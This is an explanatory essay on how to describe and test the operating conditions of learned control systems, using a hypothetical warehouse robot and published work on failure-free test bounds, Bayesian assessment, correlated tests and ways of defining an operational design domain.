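# Covering the operating conditions of learned control systems, including rare failures

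## What operating distribution, coverage and rare failure mean

A learned controller is a control system that takes its rules from data. In a conventional controller, an engineer writes rules such as "brake if the laser scanner detects an obstacle within two metres". In a learned controller, a training program adjusts many numerical parameters until the outputs, for example, imitate recorded human driving or earn a high score in a simulator. Learned controllers steer cars, move robot arms and fly drones. Some learn the whole path from camera image to motor command. In others, only certain parts are learned, often object recognition, and engineers write the rest.

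No written rule specifies what a learned controller should do in a situation missing from the data. The controller still produces an action, which may be a poor one. Anyone judging whether the system is ready therefore needs to know which situations it will meet, how often it will meet them, and how many of them the data contain.

### Conditions, and how often they occur

The operating distribution is the set of situations a system will meet in use, together with how often each occurs. Exposure is the frequency of a single condition, per run, hour or mile. Frequencies matter as much as the list of situations. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) describes a household robot that engineers train on ten tasks for the best average score. Training may make the robot worse at sweeping the floor in exchange for making it better at loading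 the dishwasher. The robot then performs badly for owners who ask it to sweep far more often than the engineers assumed, even though the training data included every task those owners request.

The operational design domain, or ODD, is the stated set of conditions under which a system's makers intend it to operate, such as certain roads, weather and hours. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), in its concept paper on machine learning applications (Issue 02, 2024), treats the ODD as a list of parameters with a range and a distribution for each. The permitted range of one parameter can depend on the value of another. For example, a drone might be allowed to fly in stronger wind by day than by night. The concept paper sets out objectives ahead of formal rules. EASA opened a public consultation on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation on 10 November 2025, according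 to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025).

The conditions a manufacturer states in an ODD can differ from the operating distribution, which describes the conditions that actually occur where the machine works. For example, a machine whose ODD says "dry floors only" can still encounter wet floors if the roof leaks.

A warehouse robot, invented for illustration and given round numbers, shows how these quantities interact. The robot carries bins from the shelves to a packing station, and one trip counts as one run. It has completed 20,000 runs without a failure. The floor is wet in 1 run in 2,000. In 20% of wet runs the robot brakes too late and slides into the shelving; on a dry floor it never fails. Its true failure rate per run is

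1/2,000 × 1/5 = 1/10,000.

The testers know only that the robot completed 20,000 runs without a failure. That many runs would include about ten wet runs and two failures on average, so seeing no failures took some luck, but not much. If the operator then buys 100 of these robots and each makes 200 runs a day, the fleet will make as many runs each day as the entire test did, and the operator should expect about two failures a day.

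### Coverage and failure

Coverage is the share of the operating conditions that the data represent. The figure depends heavily on whether one measures it by count, probability or risk. Suppose that all the training data for the warehouse robot came from dry days. The data then contain one of the two floor conditions, dry and wet, so coverage by count is 50%. Coverage by probability is 99.95%, because 1,999 runs in 2,000 take place on a dry floor. Coverage by risk is zero, because every failure happens on a wet floor. All three figures are correct, so a buyer learns almost nothing about safety from a supplier who reports "99.95% coverage" without naming the measure.

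In a related distinction, EASA calls a data set complete when it sufficiently covers the entire space of the ODD, and representative when the distribution of its key characteristics resembles that of the real inputs. These two properties can conflict. A faithful log of 20,000 warehouse runs is representative, but it contains only about ten examples of a wet floor. A data set with 10,000 dry runs and 10,000 wet ones is much closer to complete, but it no longer resembles the real conditions in the warehouse.

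Completeness also depends on which combinations of features the data includes. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (2019) gives the example of a collection of animal pictures in which the type of animal correlates with the background when it should not. The collection includes every animal and every background, but it is incomplete because some combinations of the two are missing.

A failure is an outcome that breaks a stated safety or task requirement, whether or not harm follows. The robot has failed if it slides past its stopping line, even if it touches nothing. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026), an essay by an engineer with some thirty years in self-driving car safety, similarly treats a potentially severe event as a safety issue even when luck prevents harm. EASA's glossary defines a failure as an occurrence after which a component can no longer function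 as intended. That definition suits a jammed actuator better than a controller that drives into a shelf while its hardware and software run exactly as built.

A rare case is different from a rare failure. A rare case is a condition, or a combination of ordinary features, that occurs too seldom to appear reliably in routine data. The wet floor is a rare case, and the robot fails on one wet run in five. Someone who ticks off "wet floor" after one successful run has therefore covered the case without seeing the failure.

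### Training data and test data

Developers use training data to shape the controller and test data to measure how well it works. If the training data include no wet floors, the robot has no chance to learn to brake early on them. If wet floors are missing from the test data, nobody finds out whether the robot brakes early enough. Including wet runs only in the test set would at least expose the fault, while including them only in the training set might well fix it but would leave the operator with no evidence of the fix.

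*Sufficiency of training data*, guidance from the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, sets two requirements. Training data must sufficiently cover all operating scenarios in the defined environment, and performance on test data must not fall significantly below performance in training. The second requirement guards against overfitting, in which a controller matches its training examples closely but does worse on new ones. It does not detect conditions missing from both data sets, so a robot trained and tested only on dry floors could meet it without ever being tested on wet ones.

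*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) requires three separate data sets. Developers build the model with development data and check it themselves with internal test data. Once they consider it fit for release, it is tested on verification data, which another team has collected to find realistic ways the model may fail. The developers never see this last set. Hawkins and colleagues argue that, with enough effort, developers can always find a model that handles a particular sample, but that this doesn't show the model can handle the general class of failure to which the sample belongs. If the developers knew that the verification set contained a puddle beside the loading door, they could train the robot to stop for that puddle, and it might still slide on one in aisle nine.

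The word "validation" causes confusion because machine learning developers and safety engineers use it differently. In machine learning, a validation data set is the part of the data that developers use to tune settings such as the learning rate, and EASA's glossary follows that usage. Safety engineers use "validation" more broadly to mean the evidence that a finished system is fit for its intended use.

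The right proportions of wet and dry runs also differ between training and test data. Adding runs on wet floors to the training data may help the robot. Adding them to a test gives a good estimate of how the robot handles wet floors, but the raw failure rate overstates the rate in service unless it is corrected for how often the robot actually meets wet floors.

### Why control differs from labelling pictures

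A controller's mistakes affect its later inputs, unlike those of a program that labels photographs. If the warehouse robot turns two degrees too far, its next camera image shows a different part of the aisle, and the action it takes there determines the image after that.

Much of machine learning theory assumes that examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn independently from one fixed distribution. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain why a controller that imitates an expert breaks this assumption. The training data contain the states that the expert reached. Once the learner makes a mistake, it can enter states that no competent expert would have visited. For example, if a human operator never clips a shelf, the demonstrations don't show how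 to drive away after clipping one. Because the learner has no examples of what to do in these states, its errors accumulate.

The operating distribution therefore depends on the controller as well as on the building. Suppose that a software update lets the warehouse robot take corners at twice its old speed. The floor is wet as often as before, but the robot now reaches wet corners at a speed that its test runs never included, so the old failure rate of 20% is of little use for predicting how the new version will perform. Sinha and colleagues describe the same effect in a delivery drone. Its makers fly it slowly and cautiously to gather data on how other aircraft and people behave around it, then train prediction models on those data. If the drone later flies aggressively, relying on those models, it produces encounters unlike any in the data, and the predictions can become dangerously inaccurate.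 Designers can also use this dependence to reduce risk by having the drone avoid violent manoeuvres where its data are sparse.

Failures can also cluster in time. Sinha and colleagues note that engineers typically train a perception model on shuffled images from many trips in all kinds of weather, while a vehicle on any one trip will probably meet only one kind. A weakness in rain then affects the whole trip instead of scattered frames. In the warehouse, a leaking roof may keep the floor wet for an entire shift. In that case, two failures a day is an average over many quiet days and a few very bad ones.

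### Four kinds of gap

People in the self-driving industry tend to call any awkward situation an edge case, and they do not agree on what the term means. EASA defines an edge case as a rare value of one ODD parameter, and a corner case as rare values of two or more at once. Koopman defines an edge case as anything that the training data under-represent, however common it is in the world. Yellow raincoats are not rare, for example, but his team once found a perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had included neither rain nor construction zones. Koopman's definition is more useful for setting a data requirement because it directs attention to what the data lack, and his essay illustrates four ways that data can be lacking.

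Training data can leave a gap between two well-sampled regions. Koopman gives the example of data that form two clusters, one from dry roads and one from wet roads. A road that is still damp after rain but has no puddles falls between them. The system may arbitrarily treat it as fully dry or fully wet, even though a damp road needs an intermediate response or a lot of its own data. An ODD that lists road surfaces "from dry to wet" includes the damp road, but a reviewer who checks only that the data reach both ends of the range will miss the gap.

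A situation can also lie far outside the training data, as a frozen or flooded road does for a car trained only on dry and rainy roads. The controller then has no basis for extrapolation. But such conditions are easier to name in advance, and a manufacturer can exclude ice from the ODD if the car can recognise ice and stop safely.

The third gap remains even when the training data come from the operating distribution. Koopman compares it to learning about lottery payouts from a million purchased tickets. The odds of winning the American Powerball grand prize are about 1 in 292 million, so even an unbiased sample of a million tickets has only about a 0.3% chance of including the outcome that matters most to buyers. Severe crashes are likewise rare among driven miles but matter most. Sinha and colleagues state formally that a model can predict badly on rare inputs even when the training and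 operating distributions are identical, because a finite sample represents those inputs poorly. The wet warehouse floor is an example. More routine running fills this gap slowly. The fleet of 100 robots would need about 100 days to record 1,000 wet runs and, at the given rate, would fail about 200 times in the process. Koopman considers driving harder still because it has so many rare events. Each is improbable and probably missing from the data, but their combined risk is too large to ignore.

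The last gap can arise from familiar elements alone. Any serious driving data set contains stop signs, poles and pedestrians. If a person is resting a hand on a stop sign's pole that is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross if they intend to, and drive on. If a road worker is holding the pole, the car should stop and wait until the worker turns the sign round to "slow". The two scenes look much alike but call for different behaviour, and the essential difference is whether the pole is fixed. EASA's term "novelty" fits this case better than its term "corner case", since none of the elements is rare. Novelty refers to data that fall within the ODD as written, but only because the description lacks a parameter it should have had.

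Difficult conditions combine in the same way. Hawkins and colleagues imagine a car with its high beam on in fog and rain, on an icy road, with another vehicle approaching on the wrong side. Each condition lies inside the car's operating domain, but a development set meant to represent normal operation is unlikely to contain them all together. They recommend that the verification set concentrate on such challenging conditions, so someone has to think of the combination and look for it.

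## What a long run without failure shows

The warehouse robot completed 20,000 runs without a failure, although its true failure rate was 1 in 10,000. We can use the number of runs without a failure to calculate an upper limit on how high the failure rate can plausibly be, but a clean record never shows that the rate is zero.

Suppose that the robot fails on each run with probability p, and that the outcome of one run has no influence on the next. It then completes n runs without failing with probability (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p grows. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of p that brings this probability down to 5%:

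(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0, to one decimal place. Since ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small,

p ≈ 3/n.

After 20,000 runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3/20,000, or 1.5 in 10,000. A robot with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing. The hypothetical robot's rate of 1 in 10,000 is below that bound, and the robot would pass 13.5% of the time, since 0.9999^20,000 = 0.135. At the upper bound, the fleet of 100 robots would average three failures a day instead of two.

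The log provides much weaker evidence about wet floors because it contains only about ten wet runs. The approximation 3/n is too rough for n = 10, but the exact formula gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 26%. Ten wet runs without a failure therefore don't rule out, at 95% confidence, that the robot fails on one wet run in four. The overall bound can still be low because only 1 run in 2,000 is on a wet floor, so a 26% failure rate on those runs adds only 1.3 failures per 10,000 runs to the average.

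The testers need 299 wet runs without a failure to bring the upper bound on the wet-floor failure rate below 1%. In routine operation, getting that many wet runs would take about 600,000 runs. If the testers wet the floor with a hose, one robot could do all 299 in two days.

### How the required test grew to millions of years and miles

Aviation engineers did this arithmetic before anyone applied it to self-driving cars. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a flight system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per ten-hour mission. A system at that limit fails about once in 10 billion hours. A single unit on a test bench would run for an average of more than 1.1 million years before its first failure, and 10,000 units tested side by side would need an average of 114 years to produce one. A single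 failure would give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

The two NASA researchers also asked whether developers could reach the target faster by fixing each fault as it appeared and extrapolating the improvement. They took data from an experimental program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as six bugs were removed. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the program would have to run for about 340,000 years before the last one appeared.

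Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found the same diminishing returns in test data from a command and control system. The system's estimated mean time to failure rose by a factor of about 3.6 while the total test time rose nearly twelvefold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early and programmers remove them, so the remaining faults rarely cause failures.

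How much a test can establish depends on the claim, the confidence required and the system. Later writers often credited Littlewood and Strigini with a fixed limit on what testing can demonstrate, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, but the pair rejected that reading in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). Fast computers have made very long simulated tests practical. Confidence in the results then depends on whether the simulator, and the program that decides what counts as a failure, are correct.

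The best-known version for cars came in 2016 from RAND, an American research organisation. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, started from the 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles recorded on US roads in 2013 and asked how far autonomous cars would have to drive without a death to show a rate no higher than that. The formula for the bound, turned round, gives

n = 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

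Average human drivers would have caused about three deaths over that distance. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover it. Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles at the time, and Fortune (2016) quoted a company statement in which Paddock said that even 10 million miles would not support statistical conclusions. Ten million miles without a death give an upper bound of 30 deaths per 100 million miles, about 27 times the human rate.

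Less demanding targets are practical to test. Showing that a controller fails no more than once per 1,000 runs on average takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, which many robot arms could complete in a few weeks.

### Counting what engineers knew before the test

RAND's calculation uses no knowledge of the car from before it starts driving. In practice, the car's makers have run simulations, checked the design and perhaps fitted an independent emergency braking system. Bayesian inference combines such knowledge with test results. The assessor assigns probabilities to different failure rates before the test (the prior), then updates them using the results.

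Few people can honestly state a probability for every possible failure rate, and when a test produces few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the probabilities they state. Conservative Bayesian inference lets an assessor state only part of a prior. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies it to cars. The assessor gives a confidence that the car meets an engineering goal, such as "90% confident that it is 100 times safer than human drivers". The assessor also sets a floor below which the fatality rate cannot fall, because tyres burst and engines fail even in a car with perfect software. Many priors fit these two statements, and the method uses the one that leaves the assessor with the least confidence after the test.

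If the test produces no deaths, this worst prior has a simple form. It puts 90% of the probability on a car that only just meets the goal, at 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per mile, and 10% on a car that is barely worse than a human driver, at 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. The odds in favour of the safe car begin at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1. Each mile without a death raises the odds slightly, and after n miles they have grown by a factor of e^(dn), where d is the difference between the two death rates. The required factor is 19/9, or 2.11, so

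n = ln(2.11)/(1.08 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 69 million miles.

With prior confidence of 10%, the odds start at 1 to 9 and the car needs 476 million miles. With 50%, it needs about 273 million, almost the same as RAND's figure.

The 69 million miles and RAND's 275 million are both distances needed to show that the car is at least as safe as human drivers. Zhao and colleagues at one point describe the 69 million as the distance needed to show that the car is 100 times safer, but this must be a slip. The assessor already believed the car met that hundredfold goal, and by Zhao and colleagues' own theorem no amount of driving can establish a rate below it.

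The two calculations also use "95%" differently. In RAND's calculation, it means that a car more dangerous than a human driver would have at most a 5% chance of completing the test without a death. In the Bayesian calculation, it is the confidence an assessor reaches after 69 million miles, having started at 90%. An assessor who started at 95% would not need to test the car on the road. The reduction in test miles is therefore justified only to the extent that evidence supports the initial 90%.

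Zhao and colleagues suggest two places that evidence could come from. One is a simple safety subsystem that contains no machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional means. The other is the service record of similar systems that passed similar checks. Much less of this evidence is available for a controller that learns the whole path from camera image to motor command and has no separate safety subsystem.

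#### After one failure

A single death during the test greatly increases the required distance. In the classical calculation, the 3 in 3/n becomes 4.74, so supporting the human-level claim takes 435 million miles instead of 275 million. Under the conservative method, with 90% prior confidence and a floor of 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile, the requirement rises from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. For a stricter target of 0.412 deaths per 100 million miles, Zhao and colleagues report 3.88 billion miles.

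The jump is so large because the death changes which prior is worst. The worst prior now assigns the 90% to a car at the floor, which would kill somebody about once in 10¹⁵ miles. A car that safe would almost certainly not have killed anyone during the test, so the death is strong evidence against it. The result therefore depends on where the assessor set the floor, and raising it a thousandfold reduces the 1.6 billion miles to about 920 million. When a supplier presents such a calculation after an accident, it is worth asking what the floor is and why it was chosen.

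All these figures assume that the company attributes a failure to bad luck and leaves the car unchanged. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) points out that redesigning the car in response may make the earlier mileage obsolete.

### Runs that fail together

The formula (1 − p)^n holds only if the runs are independent. In the warehouse, this means that wet floors must occur on unrelated runs. Suppose instead that a leaking roof wets the floor for a whole shift of 100 runs at a time, and that this happens in 1 shift in 2,000. The floor is still wet on 1 run in 2,000, and the robot's average failure rate is still 1 in 10,000. But a test of 20,000 runs now covers only 200 shifts, and there is a 90% chance that none of them is wet, so the faulty robot passes about 90% of the time instead of 13.5%.

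Runs that include the rare case can provide less evidence than the same number of independent runs. If all ten wet runs in the log crossed the same puddle on the same afternoon, they are closer to one observation than to ten, and one observation without a failure is compatible with failure rates of up to 95%. A reviewer should therefore count separate leaks, days and buildings as well as runs.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) lists several reasons why software failures cluster. The inputs may drift into a region that the software handles badly and stay there for a while. One failure may corrupt the software's internal state and cause the next. Or the operating conditions may grow steadily more difficult, as when an aircraft flies into worsening turbulence.

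They then calculate how much a slight doubt about whether the tests are independent weakens what an assessor can claim. After 100,000 tests without a failure, an assessor who is certain of independence can claim with 99% confidence that the probability of failure is below 4.7 in 100,000. An assessor who sees a 0.35% chance that failures tend to cluster can claim only that it is below 1 in 10.

This collapse happens because the data cannot rule out that the tests are perfectly correlated, so that they all succeed or all fail together. In that case 100,000 tests amount to a single test, and a system that fails with probability 1 in 10 passes the whole series nine times out of ten. More clean tests do not make this possibility less believable, but they do count against the possibility that the system is a good one that fails once in 100,000 runs, since such a system should have failed by now.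 Beyond some point, further success therefore lowers the assessor's confidence. This makes some sense, because a test that never produces a failure may be too easy, or the equipment that judges the outcome may be missing failures.

A few isolated failures can help, because they show that the runs do not all succeed or fail together. Confidence can then rise towards certainty, although each extra failure greatly increases the testing needed. Confidence also does not decline for a system simple enough to contain no faults, such as some reactor protection software, but it levels off short of certainty. Salako and Zhao do not expect a learned driving system to be free of faults.

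Their bound of 1 in 10 is a worst case by construction, not an estimate of a real system's failure rate. It shows how much the reassurance from a long test without failures can depend on the assumption of independence, which the test report may never mention.

### When the software or the surroundings change

A failure rate applies to one version of a controller. If the warehouse operator installs an update after run 15,000, the new version has completed 5,000 runs, and the bound on its failure rate is 6 in 10,000. The earlier runs count in full only if the update cannot have made the robot worse. Littlewood and Strigini warn that most models of software improvement assume every repair works, although a bad repair can do unlimited damage. They think the only way to become confident in a repair is to run the software for a long time without a failure caused by the repair. The concern is at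 least as serious for a learned controller, because retraining adjusts many parameters at once and can change behaviour in situations unrelated to the repair.

Zhao and colleagues calculate how much an old version's mileage can reduce the testing a new version needs. In their example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for the human-level claim at 90% prior confidence. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99% certain, it needs another 19 million miles, and at 80% certainty it needs about 170 million.

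That last figure exceeds the 69 million that the old version originally needed because the assessor had strong grounds for thinking that the old version met its engineering goal, but assumed only that the new version was probably no worse. Developers who want to reuse old test results therefore need good evidence of what an update left unchanged, or direct evidence about the new version.

The same calculation applies when the software stays the same and the car moves to another city. The warehouse shows why the place matters. The overall failure rate is the sum, over all conditions, of how often each occurs multiplied by the failure rate within it. If the operator sends the robot to a cold store where the floor is wet on 1 run in 100, its rate on wet floors may still be 20%, but its average rate becomes

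1/100 × 1/5 = 1/500.

This is 20 times the old average and 13 times the upper bound from the 20,000-run test. The test was sound for the building where it was run. An operator could have predicted the new average from the failure rate on each type of floor, but not from the old average alone.

According to Littlewood and Strigini, nobody in 1993 knew how to measure the "stress" of an environment in order to convert a reliability figure from one site to another. The conversion is easy for wet floors, since the operator can count them, but for a city it requires knowing which conditions matter.

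### What a large fleet can establish

Road testing cannot easily prove a low fatality rate in advance, but fleets now drive far enough to measure more common events. The website Understanding Robots makes this case well. Human drivers go tens of thousands of miles between serious crashes, so a passenger who enjoys a hundred flawless rides has learned little, while Waymo's more than 270 million driverless miles should allow rigorous comparisons with human drivers. RAND's own figures support the argument:

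| Human benchmark (US, 2013) | Miles needed to match it, with no failures | Miles needed to show a rate 20% lower |
|---|---|---|
| 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million | 11 billion |
| 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles | 1.6 million | 65 million |

The last column assumes that the cars really are 20% better and that the test should have an 80% chance of detecting this at 95% confidence. A fleet with 270 million miles has driven far enough to detect this improvement in injuries or crashes, but only about a fortieth of the distance needed for deaths. A larger improvement takes fewer miles to detect. Clustering also weakens a comparison based on hundreds of crashes, spread over many days and streets, less than it weakens a bound based on no crashes.

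The comparison must still be fair. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that raises the human crash rate from 190 to 382 per 100 million miles by including unreported crashes. A company that logs every scrape would look less safe than it is if compared with the lower figure. Routes and supervision matter too. Understanding Robots discounts good rides on a few hand-picked routes, or with a safety driver at the wheel, because neither shows how a car will perform alone across a whole city.

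If those matters are in order, a large fleet's record can support the claim that its cars crashed, or injured people, less often per mile than human drivers did in comparable driving. This is an average over the roads, hours, weather and software versions in that record. It is valuable evidence, and may be the most important evidence for a regulator who wants to know whether the service has reduced injuries so far.

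The fleet's record over 270 million miles does not support the claim that the cars handle each condition they will meet. A situation that arises once in 50 million miles would come up about five times in that distance. If all five encounters go well, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate in that situation is still 45%. Cars that failed at that rate would have 0.9 extra crashes per 100 million miles, which is less than half a percent of the human crash rate and too small to detect in any comparison of averages. But if every one of those crashes were fatal, that one situation would cause deaths at more than four-fifths of the human rate for all driving.

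## Describing the conditions the system will meet

An assessor needs a list of the operating conditions to find a failure rate for each one instead of a single average. To make the list, engineers identify the parameters that can vary, set a range for each, record which ones depend on one another, estimate how often each condition occurs, and mark the conditions in which a failure would be severe. The list describes both the operational design domain (ODD) and the operating distribution.

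### Drawing up the list

Parameters can concern the surroundings, other agents, the system's own state, or faults. The system's own state is easier to overlook than weather or floors. In ISO 21448 (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2022), a vehicle's operational design domain (ODD) includes its speed, computing capacity and sensing ability. The standard covers road vehicles that can behave dangerously even though nothing in them has broken. The absence of unreasonable risk from this cause is called "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers hardware and software faults, so a team that works only from ISO 21448 may leave faults off its list.

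Part of a list for the warehouse robot might look like this, again with invented figures:

| Parameter | Range | Depends on | Exposure | Worst result of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor surface | dry, damp, wet | rain, state of the roof | wet on 1 run in 2,000 | robot slides into a person |
| People in the aisle | none to four | shift, cleaning work | 1 run in 20 | injury |
| Load | 0 to 30 kg | size of order | over 25 kg on 1 run in 10 | robot overruns its stopping line |
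| Laser scanner | clean, dirty, failed | dust, time since service | dirty on 1 run in 500 | robot hits a person |

A range needs to include intermediate values, such as damp floors, and its limits may depend on the situation. *When and How Severely* (2026) examined how much sensor noise learned driving models can tolerate in six scenarios. A single noise limit for the whole operational design domain was stricter than necessary in four of them, so a manufacturer who adopted it would keep the system from operating in conditions it could handle.

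Dependences between conditions affect exposure as well as limits. If people entered the aisle regardless of the state of the floor, the robot would meet a person on a wet floor in 1 of every 40,000 runs, or about once every two days across the fleet of 100. But cleaners enter the aisle to deal with leaks. If somebody is in the aisle on half of the wet runs, the combination occurs in 1 of every 4,000 runs, or five times a day, which is ten times the rate found by multiplying the two separate exposures.

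Engineers estimate exposure from a log by labelling the runs, counting those that include a condition, and dividing by the total. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) proposes, as future work, labelling each segment of a fleet's log with the driving behaviour it contains and the ODD parameters at the time. These labels are meant to measure coverage, but they would also give exposure. Other records help with conditions the robot cannot sense. For example, if the robots work round the clock and every route crosses the leak, 1 run in 2,000 amounts to a little over four hours of wet floor a year, which a maintenance log may show.

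Engineers judge severity separately from exposure. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) summarises how ISO 21448 handles this. A developer may set a dangerous behaviour aside only if each hazard it could cause is either generally controllable or harmless. Rarity is not a criterion, so the robot sliding towards a person stays on the list however seldom it happens.

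### Working from hazards

Experts traditionally write the operational design domain (ODD) early in development, before there is much data. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) shows how experts can do this systematically for a car that parks itself. The experts start with the abilities the car needs, such as detecting an obstacle, and list for each one the broad conditions it depends on, such as weather and light.

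Analysts then choose a hazard, such as the car failing to detect an object adequately, and set out the events that could lead to a collision. When an object is present, the car has to detect it and the brakes have to stop the car in time. Analysts use a fault tree to break these events down into their causes until no further breakdown is needed, then add the conditions behind those causes to the list. Rain, fog and low sun are included because they can impair detection, and wet, snowy and gravelly surfaces because they can impair braking. An analyst can therefore put wet floors on the warehouse robot's list even if the log contains no wet runs.

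Each condition then gets measurable limits. Fog, for example, has five bands, from visibility above 1,610 metres to visibility below 60 metres. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance refine such limits with simulated runs and a decision tree, an algorithm that learns yes-or-no rules from examples. An engineer should check the resulting rules because they can contradict each other. In the published set, under the same light, fog and sun, one rule puts every speed above 43.8 km/h outside the ODD, while another allows speeds above 56.6 km/h if rainfall is at most 1.84 cm per hour. A car travelling at 60 km/h in dry weather would be both inside and outside the ODD.

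### Working from recorded data

Experts may know the range of every parameter and still struggle to write down how the parameters constrain one another. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, derive the ODD from recorded operation instead. Each recorded state is a point in a space with one dimension per parameter. The method merges records that lie closer together than the recording equipment can distinguish. Each remaining point, or anchor, then receives a bell-shaped function that equals 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance:

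αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ Σₖ ((xₖ − aᵢₖ)/wᵢₖ)²),

where x is the condition in question, aᵢ is the anchor and wᵢₖ is the function's width along parameter k. Anchors in densely sampled areas get wider functions, which bridge the gaps between neighbours. Isolated anchors get narrower ones, so the method claims little ground where data are sparse. The functions combine into a single score, called affinity:

α(x) = 1 − Πᵢ (1 − αᵢ(x)).

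If two anchors contribute 0.6 and 0.5, for example, the affinity is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. A condition belongs to the ODD if its affinity reaches a threshold. To set the threshold, developers hold back some valid records and decide what share of valid conditions they will accept excluding by mistake. They can also supply points that must lie outside the ODD. The method then repeatedly shrinks the most influential function near whichever of these points has the highest affinity, until all of them are outside.

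Christensen and colleagues prove that this shrinking always finishes. The order of the records does not affect the region, apart from tiny rounding differences. If developers accept a 10% rate of mistaken exclusions, a new valid record has at most a 10% chance of falling outside the region, provided it comes from the same source as the records held back. As the number of anchors grows, the volume where the derived region and the true one disagree approaches zero.

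This last proof assumes that the anchors are drawn uniformly from the whole true region, which a log of everyday operation rarely provides. The test case was a system that warns pilots of collisions with other aircraft. Its vertical and horizontal components each have a known ODD for comparison. Christensen and colleagues used 622,110 anchors for the vertical component and 385,925 for the horizontal one, then checked a million points for each. With the 10% threshold, more than 99% of the points that the method admitted belonged to the known ODD. But it admitted only 59% of the valid points for the vertical component and 46% for the horizontal one, because the recorded flights never entered large parts of the ODD.

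More records of the same kind would not have helped much. At the most permissive threshold tested, a random sample of 5,000 vertical anchors recovered 63% of the valid points, the same share as all 622,110 anchors.

The method is much better at excluding a hole in the middle of the data than a convex hull, the tightest shape without dents that encloses the data. Christensen and colleagues created a hole by removing situations in which two aircraft were within 300 feet vertically and at most 8 seconds from their closest approach. The convex hull of the remaining data wrongly included 55% of test points from the hole. Their method included 4.2%, and only 0.55% when they also gave it points from the hole as examples to exclude.

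A region derived this way shows where the system has operated, and Christensen and colleagues stress that this may include unsafe conditions. It doesn't show how often the system met each condition, because a state visited once affects the region as much as one visited a thousand times. The records do contain the visit counts, and developers need to keep those counts if they want to estimate exposure.

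### Working from physical limits

A robot moving at speed v needs a braking distance of at least v²/(2μg), where μ is the friction coefficient of the floor and g is gravitational acceleration. At 2 metres per second, this distance is 0.34 metres if μ is 0.6, and 1.02 metres if μ is 0.2. Asking what could make the robot stop too late therefore leads to speed and friction, and from friction to wet floors.

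Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026), in *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, apply this kind of reasoning to the J-turn, in which a reversing car spins 180 degrees and drives on forwards. The controller's developers had tuned it on dry asphalt from one starting state and reported a 90.11% success rate under those conditions.

For each physical limit, Chandra Shekar and colleagues ask how the manoeuvre could break it, which measurement would show this, which control decision would cause it, and which condition makes that decision more likely. For example, tyres can supply only a limited total force for steering and braking, and this limit falls as road friction decreases. A high peak in sideways acceleration shows that the steering required too much force. Slippery roads make this more likely, so the list of conditions includes weather.

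The resulting grid has six parameters:

- four kinds of weather (clear, cloudy, fog and rain);
- four waiting times between placing the car in the simulator and starting the manoeuvre, which determine how settled the car is;
- four reverse speeds at which the car begins to turn;
- three angles at which it begins to counter-steer;
- day or night;
- three lengths of run after the manoeuvre.

Running every combination once takes 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 1,152 simulated trials. The car passed if it turned to within 10 degrees of 180 degrees and had almost stopped rotating and sliding by the end. It completed the turn in 215 trials and passed in 195, or 16.9% of all trials.

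The starting state had the strongest effect among the physical conditions. No trial passed when the manoeuvre began half a second after placement, probably because the car was still settling on its suspension. With longer waits, between 17.0% and 27.1% passed. The two switching settings mattered as much, and they interacted. Counter-steering later helped at a reverse speed of 10 metres per second but prevented the car from completing the turn at 6 metres per second. Six of the twelve combinations of speed and angle produced no passes, while the best produced 56.2%, so an engineer who varied one setting at a time could have missed the pattern. Whether it was day or night and how long the run continued afterwards made almost no difference, as expected.

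The pass rate was no lower in rain (22.6%) than in clear or cloudy weather (20.1% in each), but it was only 4.9% in fog. The rain result doesn't show that low friction is harmless to the manoeuvre, because the simulator was unreliable about the limit of tyre grip, which was the reason for including weather among the conditions. The simulated car reached sideways accelerations of about 4.9 g, which no tyre can produce on asphalt. Two low-speed turns with a real car did confirm the simulated change of heading.

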